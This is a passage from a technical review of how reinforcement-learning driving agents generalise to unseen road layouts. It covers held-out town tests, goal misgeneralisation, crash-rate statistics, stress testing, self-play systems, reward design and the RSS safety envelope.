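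In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) tested how much a planner needs to see the traffic. They replaced its camera input with stored information from earlier drives through the same place, which described the road but not the current traffic. On NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recordings of real driving, the planner scored 91.1 out of 100, compared with 93.7 with cameras. Each NAVSIM test covers only four seconds, and the car's initial speed and acceleration often show that the human driver was already braking. On Bench2Drive, where the car starts from rest and drives much further, the success rate was 9.5% with stored information and 30.5% with cameras.

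A similar check would be useful in any held-out town. If an agent whose input includes the road but not other vehicles does almost as well as the agent with the full input, the test hardly measures collision avoidance.

Löwens and colleagues also removed two towns from the camera-based planner's training data. Its success rate in those towns was 27.7%, compared with 24.1% when it had trained there, so memorised locations do not explain its score. Leaving the test town out of training halved PlanT 2.0's score, but it also removed more of that system's training data. The effect of memorising a town evidently varies between systems and tests.

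An agent can also score perfectly in an unseen town while failing to take its surroundings into account. In *Evaluating Robustness over High Level Driving Instruction for Autonomous Driving*, Carton, Filliat and colleagues (2021) gave five agents false instructions at junctions, such as "turn left" where there was no road on the left. The agents controlled the steering, and there was no traffic. The researchers counted a drive as unsafe if the car crashed, left the road or stopped in the middle of the junction.

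| Agent | Success in the unseen town, correct instructions | Unsafe drives with false instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's labelled image as input | 100% | 35 of 60 |
| *Learning by Cheating* (trained by imitation) | 98% | 23 of 60 |
| Toromanoff and colleagues' agent | 100% | 13 of 60 |
| Camera | 49% | 16 of 60 |
| Camera, with image labelling as an extra training task | 78% | 3 of 60 |

The false-instruction tests took place in the training town, so unfamiliar roads did not cause the unsafe drives. One of the agents with a perfect score had learned to follow instructions even when they led off the road.

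### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can also keep its skills in a new setting but use them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end. Moving right had always earned the reward in training, so the agent had no experience that distinguished moving right from collecting the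 coin.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so the results need a baseline. Langosco and colleagues measured how often their agent would collect an invisible coin. In a later repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the baseline agent's 55.50%.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

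In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why rare exceptions in training may not stop an agent from learning the wrong goal. They call a level distinguishing if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly and still do badly on the right one. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible return can still produce that agent. This shows only that the failure is possible. In CoinRun, making 2% of training levels distinguishing was enough to prevent most of it.

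### What would count as evidence in a braking agent?

Suppose pedestrians in the training town cross only at marked crossings. The designer wants the agent to avoid people, but stopping at crossings would earn almost the same reward. Researchers could tell which behavior the agent learned by testing it at crossings and on plain road, with and without a pedestrian in each place. An agent that stops at empty crossings but doesn't stop for people elsewhere has at least learned a shortcut.

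The failure counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent can detect the pedestrian, because otherwise it may simply have misread the scene, and if it pursues the wrong goal competently. Its behaviour looks goal-directed if it approaches at different speeds and adjusts its braking so that it always stops at the line. If it brakes hard whenever white stripes appear, it will stop in a different place each time, and a fixed reflex explains the behaviour better. In their formal definition, Langosco and colleagues likewise compare how well a goal explains the agent's behaviour with how well a policy without one does.

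None of the four recent studies of unseen towns ran such a test. In many of their failures, the car got stuck or left its lane, which looks more like lost skill than a wrong goal. A simpler explanation for some crashes is that the reward made risky driving worthwhile. An agent trained on such a reward is pursuing the goal it was given, and should take similar risks in its training town.

### How much can 100 drives show?

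If an agent's true crash rate is p and its drives are independent, the chance of n drives without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 100 drives without a crash, the true crash rate could still be about 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 crash-free drives. Both figures come from an approximation called the rule of three, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

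Drives are often not independent. If the 100 drives are ten repeats of each of ten routes, and every repeat of a route ends the same way, there are really only ten trials, and the limit rises from 3% to 26%. Testing in only a few towns also leaves the limit high. An agent that does well in seven unseen towns could still do badly in up to 35% of the others, if we treat the seven as a random sample of possible towns.

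Comparing agents also takes many drives. If one agent crashes in 5 of 100 drives and another in 10 of 100, the second may not be more dangerous, because two equally safe agents would differ by at least that much nearly one time in five.

Two agents trained with the same code can turn out differently because training starts from random network weights and involves random exploration. A thousand test drives with one trained agent can show how safe that agent is, but they reveal little about the method that produced it. To evaluate the method, researchers have to train several agents and report how much their results vary.

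PlanT 2.0's average score differed by 15 points depending on whether the test town was in its training data. The standard deviation over three training runs was 2.9 points in both cases, so luck in training is unlikely to explain the gap. On Bench2Drive, Gerstenecker and colleagues report a new record of 92.4 for PlanT 2.0, compared with 91.85 for Think2Drive, an earlier agent trained with reinforcement learning. That lead is only a third of the standard deviation between their own training runs (1.7), and Think2Drive had the higher success rate.

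### When an unseen town stops being unseen

Test scores in a held-out town can influence which version of an agent researchers publish, even if no version trained there. Suppose they test 20 versions on 100 drives each in that town, and every version would succeed in 80% of drives in the long run. Chance alone will give the top-scoring version a score of about 87%. Publishing that score would overstate the version's ability by about 7 points, and its score will probably fall back to about 80% in a fresh town.

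The same thing happens across a field when researchers keep the ideas that work in one town and drop the rest. CARLA's Town 2 has been a test town since 2017, when the developers' reinforcement-learning agent completed 3% of its navigation drives there without traffic. By 2021, three of the five agents that Carton and colleagues tested scored between 98% and 100% on that task. Most of this improvement was surely real, but the Town 2 scores can't show how much, because researchers had chosen which methods to keep partly by how well they worked there. The top scores were also too close together to rank the best agents.

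A ban on training with the test routes, like the one in *Fail2Drive*, does not stop anyone from testing ten designs on those routes and keeping the one with the best score. Secret test routes offer better protection, especially if the organisers limit how often each team can submit.

### Searching for the crash

Testing in a held-out town measures how an agent performs on a set of chosen or random drives. If a certain combination of events causes a crash once in 2,000 drives, a test of 100 drives has about a 5% chance of including it. Other testing methods search for such combinations deliberately.

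Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely way to make a system fail. The learner controls the system's surroundings rather than the system itself. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) applied the method to an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a simulated car that approaches a pedestrian crossing at up to 40 km/h. The car does not steer. A version of the Intelligent Driver Model controls its speed and treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as a car to follow.

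At each step the learner chooses how the pedestrians accelerate and what errors the car's sensors make. Its reward is

- 0 if the car hits a pedestrian
- −log(1 + M) at every other step, where M measures how far the movements and errors are from what is normal
- −10,000 − 1,000 × the distance between car and pedestrian, if time runs out without a collision.

The large final penalty pushes the learner to cause a crash, and the small penalties at each step push it towards a believable one. In two of three scenarios, it found crashes in which a pedestrian turned towards the car, and Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for those. In the third, a pedestrian who started further from the road kept walking and was hit. The total penalty was only 1.7, compared with 62 and 52 in the other two, so this crash needed almost no unusual behaviour. It exposed a real fault in the car, which ignored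 people until they stepped into the road.

Koren and colleagues suggest limiting the search to crashes that are the car's fault, but that requires a formal definition of fault. Without one, someone has to sort the results by hand.

Fuzzing is a software-testing method in which one program feeds another huge numbers of altered inputs to make it fail. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, 2021) adapts this to learned policies by altering the starting situation and concentrating on situations where small changes strongly affect the policy. In 12 hours, it found more than 80 crash-triggering sequences for each of five models, some of them driving models.

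Kang and colleagues compared five such methods with random testing in CARLA. They tested Roach, a reinforcement-learning agent that controls both steering and speed and receives a top-down picture drawn from the simulator's data. Each test case consists of 66 numbers that set the route, the weather, and the starting positions of Roach and the other vehicles. The table shows averages over five 12-hour searches for four of the methods.

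| Method | Failures found | Share of tests | Groups of similar failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 157 | 6.6% | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz, updated version | 291 | 15.2% | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz, which aims for variety | 195 | 9.0% | 4.2 |
| G-Model, which generates unusual cases | 188 | 7.9% | 10.4 |

MDPFuzz found the most failures, but they were very similar to one another. Its count had a standard deviation of about 160 failures between searches, so its lead over random testing on this agent is uncertain. The other two methods found fewer failures than random testing. Different methods almost never found failures from the same starting cases, which suggests that each missed many failures. Kang and colleagues also count a drive as a crash if the car does not arrive within 200 steps, so some of these "crashes" may be cars that waited too long.

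The search is designed to find failures, so the 15.2% does not estimate how often Roach would fail in normal driving. Repairing the failures that a search finds does not necessarily make an agent safer. When Kang and colleagues retrained a simulated two-legged robot on the failures that one method found, random testing found 48% more failures than before the retraining.

Lee also describes a version of adaptive stress testing that looks for cases where one system fails and another does not. Running it with a learned agent and a competent reference driver would filter out unavoidable crashes during the search. Neither Koren and colleagues nor Kang and colleagues altered the shape of the road, but a search could vary a junction's width or a bend's radius in the same way as a car's position.

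## Which kinds of training carry over to new layouts?

Training on varied roads and in varied traffic carries over best to new layouts. The strongest results come from agents that practise for thousands of simulated years against copies of themselves, on maps that the simulator distorts at random. These agents steer as well as control speed, and they receive exact positions, so their scores are only indirect evidence about an agent that controls only throttle and brake.

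### How many maps does an agent need?

An agent that trains in one town may never meet a roundabout. Suppose a kind of junction appears in 5% of maps. If the maps are independent, the chance that N training maps all lack it is 0.95ᴺ, which is 95% for one map, 60% for ten and 0.6% for a hundred. CARLA has far fewer than a hundred towns, so researchers who want that many layouts have to generate them.

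MetaDrive, an open-source simulator from 2021, generates road maps by joining blocks such as straight roads, curves, ramps, forks, roundabouts, T-junctions and crossroads. The program attaches a new block to a free end of the road, checks that it doesn't overlap the rest of the map, and tries again if it does. With seven types of block, a three-block map allows 7³ = 343 sequences, and MetaDrive also varies details such as the radius of a curve. Researchers can train an agent on as many maps as they like and test it on maps it hasn't seen.

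MetaDrive's developers tested agents that controlled steering as well as throttle and brake. Agents trained on a few maps did well on those maps and much worse on new ones, and success on new maps rose as the developers added training maps. Memorising would produce this pattern. The training and test maps came from the same generator, so the test covers only new arrangements of familiar road segments.

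Recorded traffic is another source of layouts. The agents in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) trained on scenes from Waymo's recordings, with up to 64 cars learning at once. They reached 99.8% of their goals in 10,000 scenes kept out of training. The CARLA studies used much less varied training layouts. *Dreaming Across Towns* used two training towns. Toromanoff and colleagues trained one agent in three towns and another in a single town, and the three-town agent did better in only one of the two unfamiliar towns.

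### Thousands of years of self-play

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained an agent on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, moves boxes around a map instead of drawing images, which makes it fast enough for eight graphics processors to run 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. It simulates 42 years of driving per hour and costs under $5 per million kilometres, or no more than about $8,000 for the full training run. That run took less than ten days and covered about 9,500 years of driving, nearly 300,000 times as much as the reinforcement-learning agent in the first CARLA experiment had.

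GIGAFLOW uses only eight maps, derived from CARLA's, with 136 km of lanes in total. It distorts them at random by rescaling, shearing and mirroring. Rescaling affects the timing of a turn. For example, enlarging a map by 30% makes a 15-metre junction 19.5 metres wide, so a car accelerating from rest at 2 m/s² needs 4.4 seconds to cross it instead of 3.9. An agent that has memorised one safe gap will fail on the enlarged map, so agents have to learn how the gap depends on the junction's width. Mirroring turns a map with right-hand traffic into one with left-hand traffic.

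The agent can learn this because its input describes the road. It receives up to 80 points spaced 40 metres apart along nearby lanes, each with the lane's width and direction and the distance to the goal. Another 80 points, about a metre apart, mark the nearest edges of the road. The agent also receives the curvature of its lane, the speed limit, stop lines and traffic lights, and the size, position, heading and speed of the 20 nearest road users. All positions are relative to the agent's own vehicle, so nothing in the input identifies the map.

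Every 0.3 seconds, the agent chooses one of four changes in its forward acceleration and one of three in its sideways acceleration, which makes 12 combinations. A version that did not steer would choose only among the four forward changes.

### Other drivers with hidden preferences

The reward gives the agent points for reaching its goals and for staying centred in and aligned with its lane. It deducts points for collisions, for running red lights or stop signs, and for accelerating or jerking too hard. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues wrote no special scenarios and used no recordings of human drivers.

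Unusually, every road user gets its own randomly chosen weights for these parts. One network controls all of them, including trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, and receives the weights of whichever one it is controlling. Some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. An agent doesn't know the weights or goals of the others, so in a left turn it has to be ready for an oncoming car to give way or not. Tang and colleagues wrote three types of driver by hand for the same purpose, whereas here the variety comes from the learning agent itself, and the other drivers improve along with it.

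Most driving is uneventful, which causes the problem Chae and colleagues had when crashes became rare in their agent's memory. GIGAFLOW addresses this by comparing how well each action turned out with the value network's prediction, then discarding the steps where the two nearly match, which can be up to 80% of the total. Training then concentrates on actions that turned out better or worse than predicted.

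In a test where three streams of traffic had to merge into one without traffic lights, the agents at first managed only the right turn. They learned the harder manoeuvres, the unprotected left turn and the U-turn, later, and all the agents succeeded reliably after a trillion steps. An agent trained for only a few million steps may therefore fail at left turns because it has had too little practice, even if its reward and input are suitable.

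### GIGAFLOW's scores on roads it never trained on

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested one trained agent on three benchmarks without further training. Two of the benchmarks, nuPlan and Waymax, simulate real roads. nuPlan is built from drives recorded in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, and Waymax from Waymo's recordings in several American cities. In both, the agent drives among simulated cars that react to it according to versions of the Intelligent Driver Model.

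On nuPlan, the agent scored 93.8 out of 100, higher than planners built for that benchmark. The score combines progress, comfort, obedience to speed limits and time to collision, and at-fault collisions lower it sharply. The agent had 15 collisions in 1,118 drives. According to the researchers' own analysis, nine were unavoidable because of sensor noise or because vehicles overlapped at the start of the drive, four involved pedestrians who walked into the car while it was stopped or swerving, and two happened when another driver ran a red light. Even if none was the agent's fault, the true at-fault collision rate could be as high as about 0.3% per drive, with 95% confidence.

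On Waymax, the agent had 187 collisions in 44,097 drives (0.4%), and the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five of them. An independent assessment of blame would be more convincing, but the total is low even if all 187 count. Each drive lasts 8 to 14 seconds and covers less than 100 metres, so few contain more than one difficult decision.

GIGAFLOW's CARLA scores are weaker evidence about how it handles new layouts, because its training maps were distorted versions of CARLA's own. It scored between 92 and 99 out of 100 on three older CARLA benchmarks, on routes of 1 to 3 km. Those tests differed from its training more in traffic, vehicle physics and scripted events than in roads.

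Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also report that the agent drove over 3 million km, or 17.5 years, between incidents. They compare this with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers. But in the agent's test, every other road user was a copy of the agent, with its weights set to favour safety, and the simulator added less noise than in training. The result shows that the copies very rarely have incidents with one another, but not that the agent is safer than human drivers when the other road users are people.

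### Five towns against half a million scenes

Wu, Rangesh and colleagues at the company Applied Intuition built a similar system with more varied surroundings, described in *TerraZero* (2026). Besides copies of the agent, its worlds contain parked cars, crash sites, roadworks, jaywalking pedestrians, and cars that follow hand-written rules. The main agent scored 94.19 on nuPlan, slightly above GIGAFLOW, but it trained on nuPlan's maps, so that score does not measure how well it handles new layouts. On InterPlan, a harder set of scenes with roadworks, accidents and jaywalking pedestrians, it scored 70.87, compared with 63.66 for the next best planner.

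In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues tested the effect of layout more directly. They trained five agents with the same method on different maps: Waymo's, all four nuPlan cities, nuPlan's American cities, Las Vegas alone, and five CARLA towns. They then tested each agent on Waymo's scenes and in each of the four nuPlan cities, using about 100 scenes for each pairing. The safety score runs from 0 to 1 and is the lowest of four marks, for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, driving in the right direction and keeping a safe time to collision.

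The training maps made almost no difference to the agents' average safety scores, which ranged only from 0.722 to 0.740. The agent trained on the five CARLA towns scored 0.722, barely behind agents trained on hundreds of thousands of real scenes. The test city mattered far more. All five agents, including the one trained only in Las Vegas, did badly there, with an average of 0.544. They averaged more than 0.8 in the other nuPlan cities. The agent trained in American cities had no training with left-hand traffic, yet its driving in Singapore was about as humanlike as that of the agent whose maps included Singapore, with realism scores of 0.747 and 0.748.

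This seems to conflict with MetaDrive's result that more maps help. The likely explanation is that the number of maps is a poor measure of variety. Each CARLA town contains many junctions, and Wu and colleagues change the starting points, goals, traffic, vehicle sizes and traffic lights in every episode. An agent that always drives the same short road from the same end gets much less variety from each map. Five towns may be enough if the agent uses all their roads in many different ways.

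The results rule out a collapse on new layouts like the one Huang and colleagues measured in CARLA, but not a small loss. If each scene scored either 0 or 1, chance alone would give each agent's average a standard error of about 0.02, so a real loss of 0.02 or 0.03 could go unnoticed. The safety score also leaves out progress, so an agent could raise it by driving slowly. The other cars replayed their recorded movements and didn't react to the agent.

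Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, in *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, give further evidence that training in synthetic towns can be enough for agents to handle new layouts. Their agents trained only on CARLA maps and came close to the best results on planning benchmarks without further training. OpenGigaflow's code and trained agents are public, unlike GIGAFLOW's, and training needs one graphics processor instead of eight. The team is partly new, but Eugene Vinitsky worked on both systems, so this is not a fully independent replication.

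### One real city was not enough

Another self-play attempt did much worse on new layouts. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained agents on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them in a real car. The map has 436 km of lanes, more than three times the total of GIGAFLOW's eight maps. They then tested the agents in CARLA's towns, which were new to them. The agents received exact input and controlled steering as well as speed. On the three benchmarks where GIGAFLOW scored 92 to 99, their two agents scored between 17 and 30.

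The reasons are more informative than the scores. The better of the two at avoiding collisions, which uses a network design called a Transformer, hit 15 vehicles and one pedestrian over all three benchmarks, with every route driven three times. Its rate of collisions with vehicles was lower than GIGAFLOW's on one benchmark and higher on the other two. It lost most of its points in other ways:

- It ran red lights. In about 84% of the 110 cases the researchers examined, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed, which their own simulator allowed and CARLA does not. In the rest, the agent drove round the line in the oncoming lane, because the training reward penalised only crossing the line.
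- It ignored stop signs, since nothing in its reward favoured stopping at them. In 62% of 117 cases, there was no other vehicle it had to deal with. In 24%, it gave way but stopped in the wrong place, and in 14% it created a dangerous situation.
- It left its route or got stuck. Some cars stopped in the middle of tight turns although there was room to continue, and Sisask and colleagues suspect that this was because Tartu has few turns like them.

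Only the failures on tight turns are clearly due to the layout. Many of the others come from differences in the rules, which a table listing results by town name would not show. An agent with fixed steering could not have driven around the stop line or taken the wrong road, but it could have stopped halfway through a turn.

Sisask and colleagues also varied the car during training, multiplying the agent's steering and acceleration commands in each episode by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Without this, the agents made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where the vehicles respond less directly. An agent that controls only speed would face the same problem with its pedals, because braking 10% weaker than expected lengthens the stopping distance by 11%.

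Early agents took bends at impossible speeds, so the researchers also varied the limit on the tyres' grip, between 0.7 and 1.3 times the acceleration of gravity, without revealing the value to the agent. On a bend with a radius of 20 metres, the highest possible speed is then between 42 and 57 km/h. An agent that does not know the grip has to slow down enough for the lowest value. This can teach caution in bends on any map, but it concerns only speed.

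### Worlds that start from recorded drives

*DriveZero* (2026) builds its training worlds from recorded traffic instead of placing cars at random. Its teacher agent, DriveRL, trained with PPO in worlds that each started from one of 922,703 nuPlan scenes. The other cars repeated their recorded movements in half of these worlds and followed the Intelligent Driver Model in the other half. The DriveZero planner itself takes camera images as input.

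DriveRL trained for about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors. If one agent learned in each world, it trained for roughly 52 billion steps of 0.2 seconds each, or 330 years of driving. That is a thirtieth of GIGAFLOW's driving time, but far more than any agent trained in CARLA had.

Starting from recordings gives the agent real junctions with realistic traffic, but replayed cars can't respond to it. If the agent brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, a replayed car behind will drive into it, so the agent may learn that early braking is dangerous. Mixing in cars that react reduces this problem. Recorded scenes also contain few emergencies, whereas half-trained agents in self-play cause them constantly. Because nuPlan's recordings come from only four cities, DriveRL's nuPlan tests can't distinguish general driving skill from familiarity with those cities. Charraut and colleagues report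 that OpenGigaflow's agents match DriveZero's benchmark performance without using any recorded drives.

### A reward with one source of points

Self-play is one way to use more training, but Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found in *CaRL* that an agent's reward can prevent it from benefiting from more training. They started from Roach, the agent on which Kang and colleagues tried their search methods. Roach's reward sums separate terms for speed, position and heading, based on what a hand-written driving program would do.

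With this reward, some agents learned to wait at green lights. A car stopped at a red light is at the correct speed, so it collects points at every step. Lights in CARLA stay red longer than they stay green, so an agent can sit through the short green phase and continue collecting points when the light turns red again.

CaRL's reward is simpler:

reward = share of the route completed in this step × soft penalties − T

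The share is in percentage points, so a whole route is worth 100. The soft penalties are factors between 0 and 1 that reduce the gain when, for example, the car is speeding. A collision or a red-light violation ends the episode and subtracts T = 1. Waiting at a green light earns nothing, and the agent can't collect more than 100 points however long it drives.

The benefit appeared when Jaeger and colleagues enlarged the mini-batch, the set of stored steps averaged in each network update. Larger batches let many simulators run in parallel. The scores are out of 100, on a benchmark in Towns 1 to 6.

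| Reward | 256 steps per batch | 1,024 steps per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's sum of terms | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL's single source of points | 21 | 38 |

With the larger batch, the agent trained on Roach's reward stayed in place on many routes, where it still earned points for position and heading. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more steps removes the random variation that would otherwise help an agent break out of this behavior. The simple reward gives the agent fewer ways to get stuck like this, but it also gives less guidance, and the agent did worse with it when the batch was small.

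Increasing CaRL's training from 10 million to 300 million steps raised its score from 31 to 64. Roach scored 22, and a rule-based driver that drove more slowly and knew in advance which dangerous events would occur scored 73. CaRL hit other vehicles 85% less often than Roach did. Most of its 42-point lead over Roach came from the extra training, which the simple reward made possible.

### What a crash costs under this reward

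Under CaRL's reward, an agent that crashes loses the points it could have earned on the rest of its route. If 40% of the route remains, it loses up to 40 points, plus a 1-point penalty. The agent also gets no bonus for finishing early. This design seems to remove the trade-off between time and safety that led Isele and colleagues' agents to take risks at junctions.

Even without a bonus for speed, discounting makes an agent trade safety for time. Suppose an agent decides ten times a second, with γ = 0.99, and can either turn left now or wait five seconds for a safe gap. Waiting delays all its future reward by 50 steps, which reduces the present value of that reward to 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%. Ignoring the terminal penalty, turning now is better unless the chance of a crash is above 39%. With γ = 0.999, the limit is about 5%. A designer who drops the speed bonus therefore still has to choose γ carefully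 or increase T.

CaRL still has two main failures in CARLA. It misses motorway exits, which an agent with a fixed path cannot do, and it gets hit from behind in scenes where another car runs a red light. An agent that controls only its speed could well have the second problem too, because braking for the car in front puts it at risk of being hit by the car behind, as in the three-car tests by Chen and colleagues.

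Neither of CaRL's benchmarks tests new towns, as Jaeger and colleagues point out. They trained and tested in the same six CARLA towns, and trained again from scratch on nuPlan before testing there. The nuPlan scores in reactive traffic allow a comparison with agents that trained elsewhere.

| Planner | How it was made | Roads it trained on | nuPlan score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerraZero | Self-play | nuPlan's cities | 94.2 |
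| GIGAFLOW | Self-play | Distorted CARLA maps | 93.8 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | None | 92.1 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning with the simple reward | nuPlan's cities | 90.6 |
| Diffusion Planner | Copying human drivers | nuPlan's cities | 82.7 |

GIGAFLOW did better in cities it had never driven in than CaRL did in cities where it trained, so a well-trained agent need not do much worse on unfamiliar layouts. The comparison doesn't show that self-play is better than CaRL's method for the same amount of training, because GIGAFLOW trained for about 2,000 times as many steps. The rule-based planner's score of 92.1 shows that on ordinary roads, careful rules carry over to new layouts about as well as anything learned.

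### Practising on the map of the new city

Operators usually have a map of a new city before they run cars there. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) use the map for extra training. Their method, NOMAD, starts with an agent that has learned to copy human drivers in one city. It then builds a simulator from the new city's lanes, speed limits and typical traffic density, places cars at random, and trains the agent there by self-play. It uses recordings of driving in the new city only to measure the result.

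The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. By itself this would allow very risky driving, since an attempt has a positive expected reward as long as fewer than 57% of attempts fail. What keeps the agent sensible is a penalty for departing from the original policy. For each situation the penalty is

Σ π₀(a) × log(π₀(a)/π(a))

summed over the possible actions a, where π₀ is the policy from the first city and π the new one. If the original policy chose an action half of the time and the new one chooses it 5% of the time, that action adds 1.15 to the sum. An action that goes from 5% to 50% takes off only 0.12. The agent can learn new habits fairly freely, but it pays heavily for dropping the old ones.

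An agent from Boston succeeded in 42% of drives in Singapore before this training and in over 90% after it. Its driving also became more like that of human drivers there. Each drive lasts nine seconds and counts as a success if the car gets close enough to its goal in that time.

The figure of over 90% measures adaptation rather than zero-shot performance, because NOMAD's agent had already trained on the test city's map. The zero-shot result is 42%. The higher figure shows how well an agent can prepare for a city known in advance, not how well it copes with a junction that was on none of its training maps. Such preparation would not help on the day a road layout changes.

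The low starting point also contrasts with the result in TerraZero, whose agent, trained in American cities, lost no measurable performance in Singapore. Wang and colleagues' original agent had copied drivers in a single city with right-hand traffic, while TerraZero's had practised through self-play in several cities, with random goals and traffic. The studies measured success differently, so it isn't clear which difference in training mattered. Still, the results suggest that copying one city's drivers teaches more local habits than self-play does.

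### Training against an adversary

A designer can also make training harder without changing the roads. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a method called IGCARL (intelligent general-sum constrained adversarial reinforcement learning), which trains an agent to make unprotected left turns while a second agent attacks it. Both agents learn, so each improves in response to the other, whereas in adaptive stress testing only the agent trying to cause crashes learns.

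IGCARL rewards the adversary for causing dangerous events such as collisions, and lets it plan an attack over several steps. The game is "general-sum" because the adversary's reward is not just the driver's reward with the sign reversed. If it were, the adversary could do well by making the driver slow or uncomfortable. A constraint on the driving agent's learning keeps the attacks from changing its policy too much. The trained agent completed more turns under attack than agents trained with earlier robustness methods.

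These tests expose agents to attacks, not to new layouts. Training against an adversary can teach an agent to leave a margin for an oncoming car that behaves badly, and that margin would also help at a wider junction if it happened to be large enough. But an agent that doesn't receive the junction's width as input still can't tell when a turn will take longer. Adversarial training is therefore a useful addition to training on varied maps, but can't replace it.

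### How much of this applies to an agent that does not steer?

None of the large self-play systems has been tried with speed control alone, but some of their success should carry over. The agents that did well on new roads received the shape of the road around them as input, and they trained with random starting points, traffic and vehicle responses. The benefits of that input and variety do not depend on steering. The typical speed-only agent receives a short list of cars as input and is trained at one junction. Researchers could give it the same kind of input and training, and it should have less to learn because it has four actions instead of twelve.

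Fixed steering would also remove a large share of the failures, because an agent that doesn't steer can't miss an exit, take a wrong turn or detour round a stop line. The remaining failures are mostly errors of timing or speed, such as entering a junction at the wrong moment or taking a bend too fast.

But some of the low collision rates depend on steering. GIGAFLOW's agent changes lanes to avoid a car that cuts in and drives around one that stops unexpectedly. Its braking is limited to 5 m/s², so it needs 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If an obstacle appears 15 metres ahead at that speed, the agent can sometimes swerve around it, but a speed-only agent with the same brakes will hit it. To avoid the collision, the speed-only agent would have to drive more slowly wherever an obstacle could appear that close. Self-play might teach it to do this, but no published score shows that it does.

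If every car in self-play controls only its speed and keeps perfectly to its lane, the agent never meets one that swings wide or cuts a corner. It would be better to let the other cars steer and fix only the learning car's path. Researchers could easily use the same arrangement to test how much of an agent's safety comes from steering. They could take a public agent such as OpenGigaflow's, hand the steering to a lane-keeping rule, run it again on the same benchmarks, and measure the rise in collisions.

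The other large difference from a real car is that these agents receive exact positions. GIGAFLOW's agent coped with some errors in the recordings behind nuPlan and Waymax, such as missing traffic lights and obstacles that appear at the last moment, but it still received a list of objects and a finished map. According to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), all earlier self-play results in driving used this kind of input. That study instead trains agents on simulated camera views, using a fast simulator called Gigapixel. To reduce the amount of driving needed, it replaces reinforcement learning with DAgger, in which the agent drives and learns from what an expert would have done in the situations it gets into. Most results for camera-based agents on new layouts still come from the CARLA towns, where unfamiliar buildings and textures can matter as much as the roads.

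## What would such a controller need before it drove on real roads?

Every collision rate given so far comes from a simulator. Before a learned policy controlled a real car's throttle and brake, it would need a fixed safety rule that can overrule it, because nobody can predict every mistake it might make on an unfamiliar road. Its designers would also need evidence from real vehicles, and official braking tests provide less of that than one might expect.

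### A rule that overrules the agent

Engineers call such a rule a safety envelope. Several times a second, the learned policy proposes an acceleration, and the envelope checks whether the car would still have room to stop. If not, the envelope substitutes braking. This is easy to do for an agent that controls only speed, because the envelope needs to cap just the acceleration. The envelope calculates a limit for each nearby vehicle and applies the lowest.

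The best-known safety envelope is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They point out that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from hitting it. RSS has the narrower aim that the car should never cause a crash, provided other drivers stay within reasonable limits.

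For following another car, RSS assumes a bad but plausible sequence. The car ahead brakes hard. The ego vehicle keeps accelerating until it responds, and then brakes only moderately. The smallest safe gap is

d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero if that is negative. Here v is the ego vehicle's speed, u the speed of the car ahead, ρ the response time, a the most the ego vehicle might accelerate during that time, b the braking it can be relied on to achieve, and B the hardest braking expected from the car ahead.

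Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The ego vehicle covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s before it responds, then needs 55.1 metres to stop. The car ahead stops in 25 metres, so the gap must be at least 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

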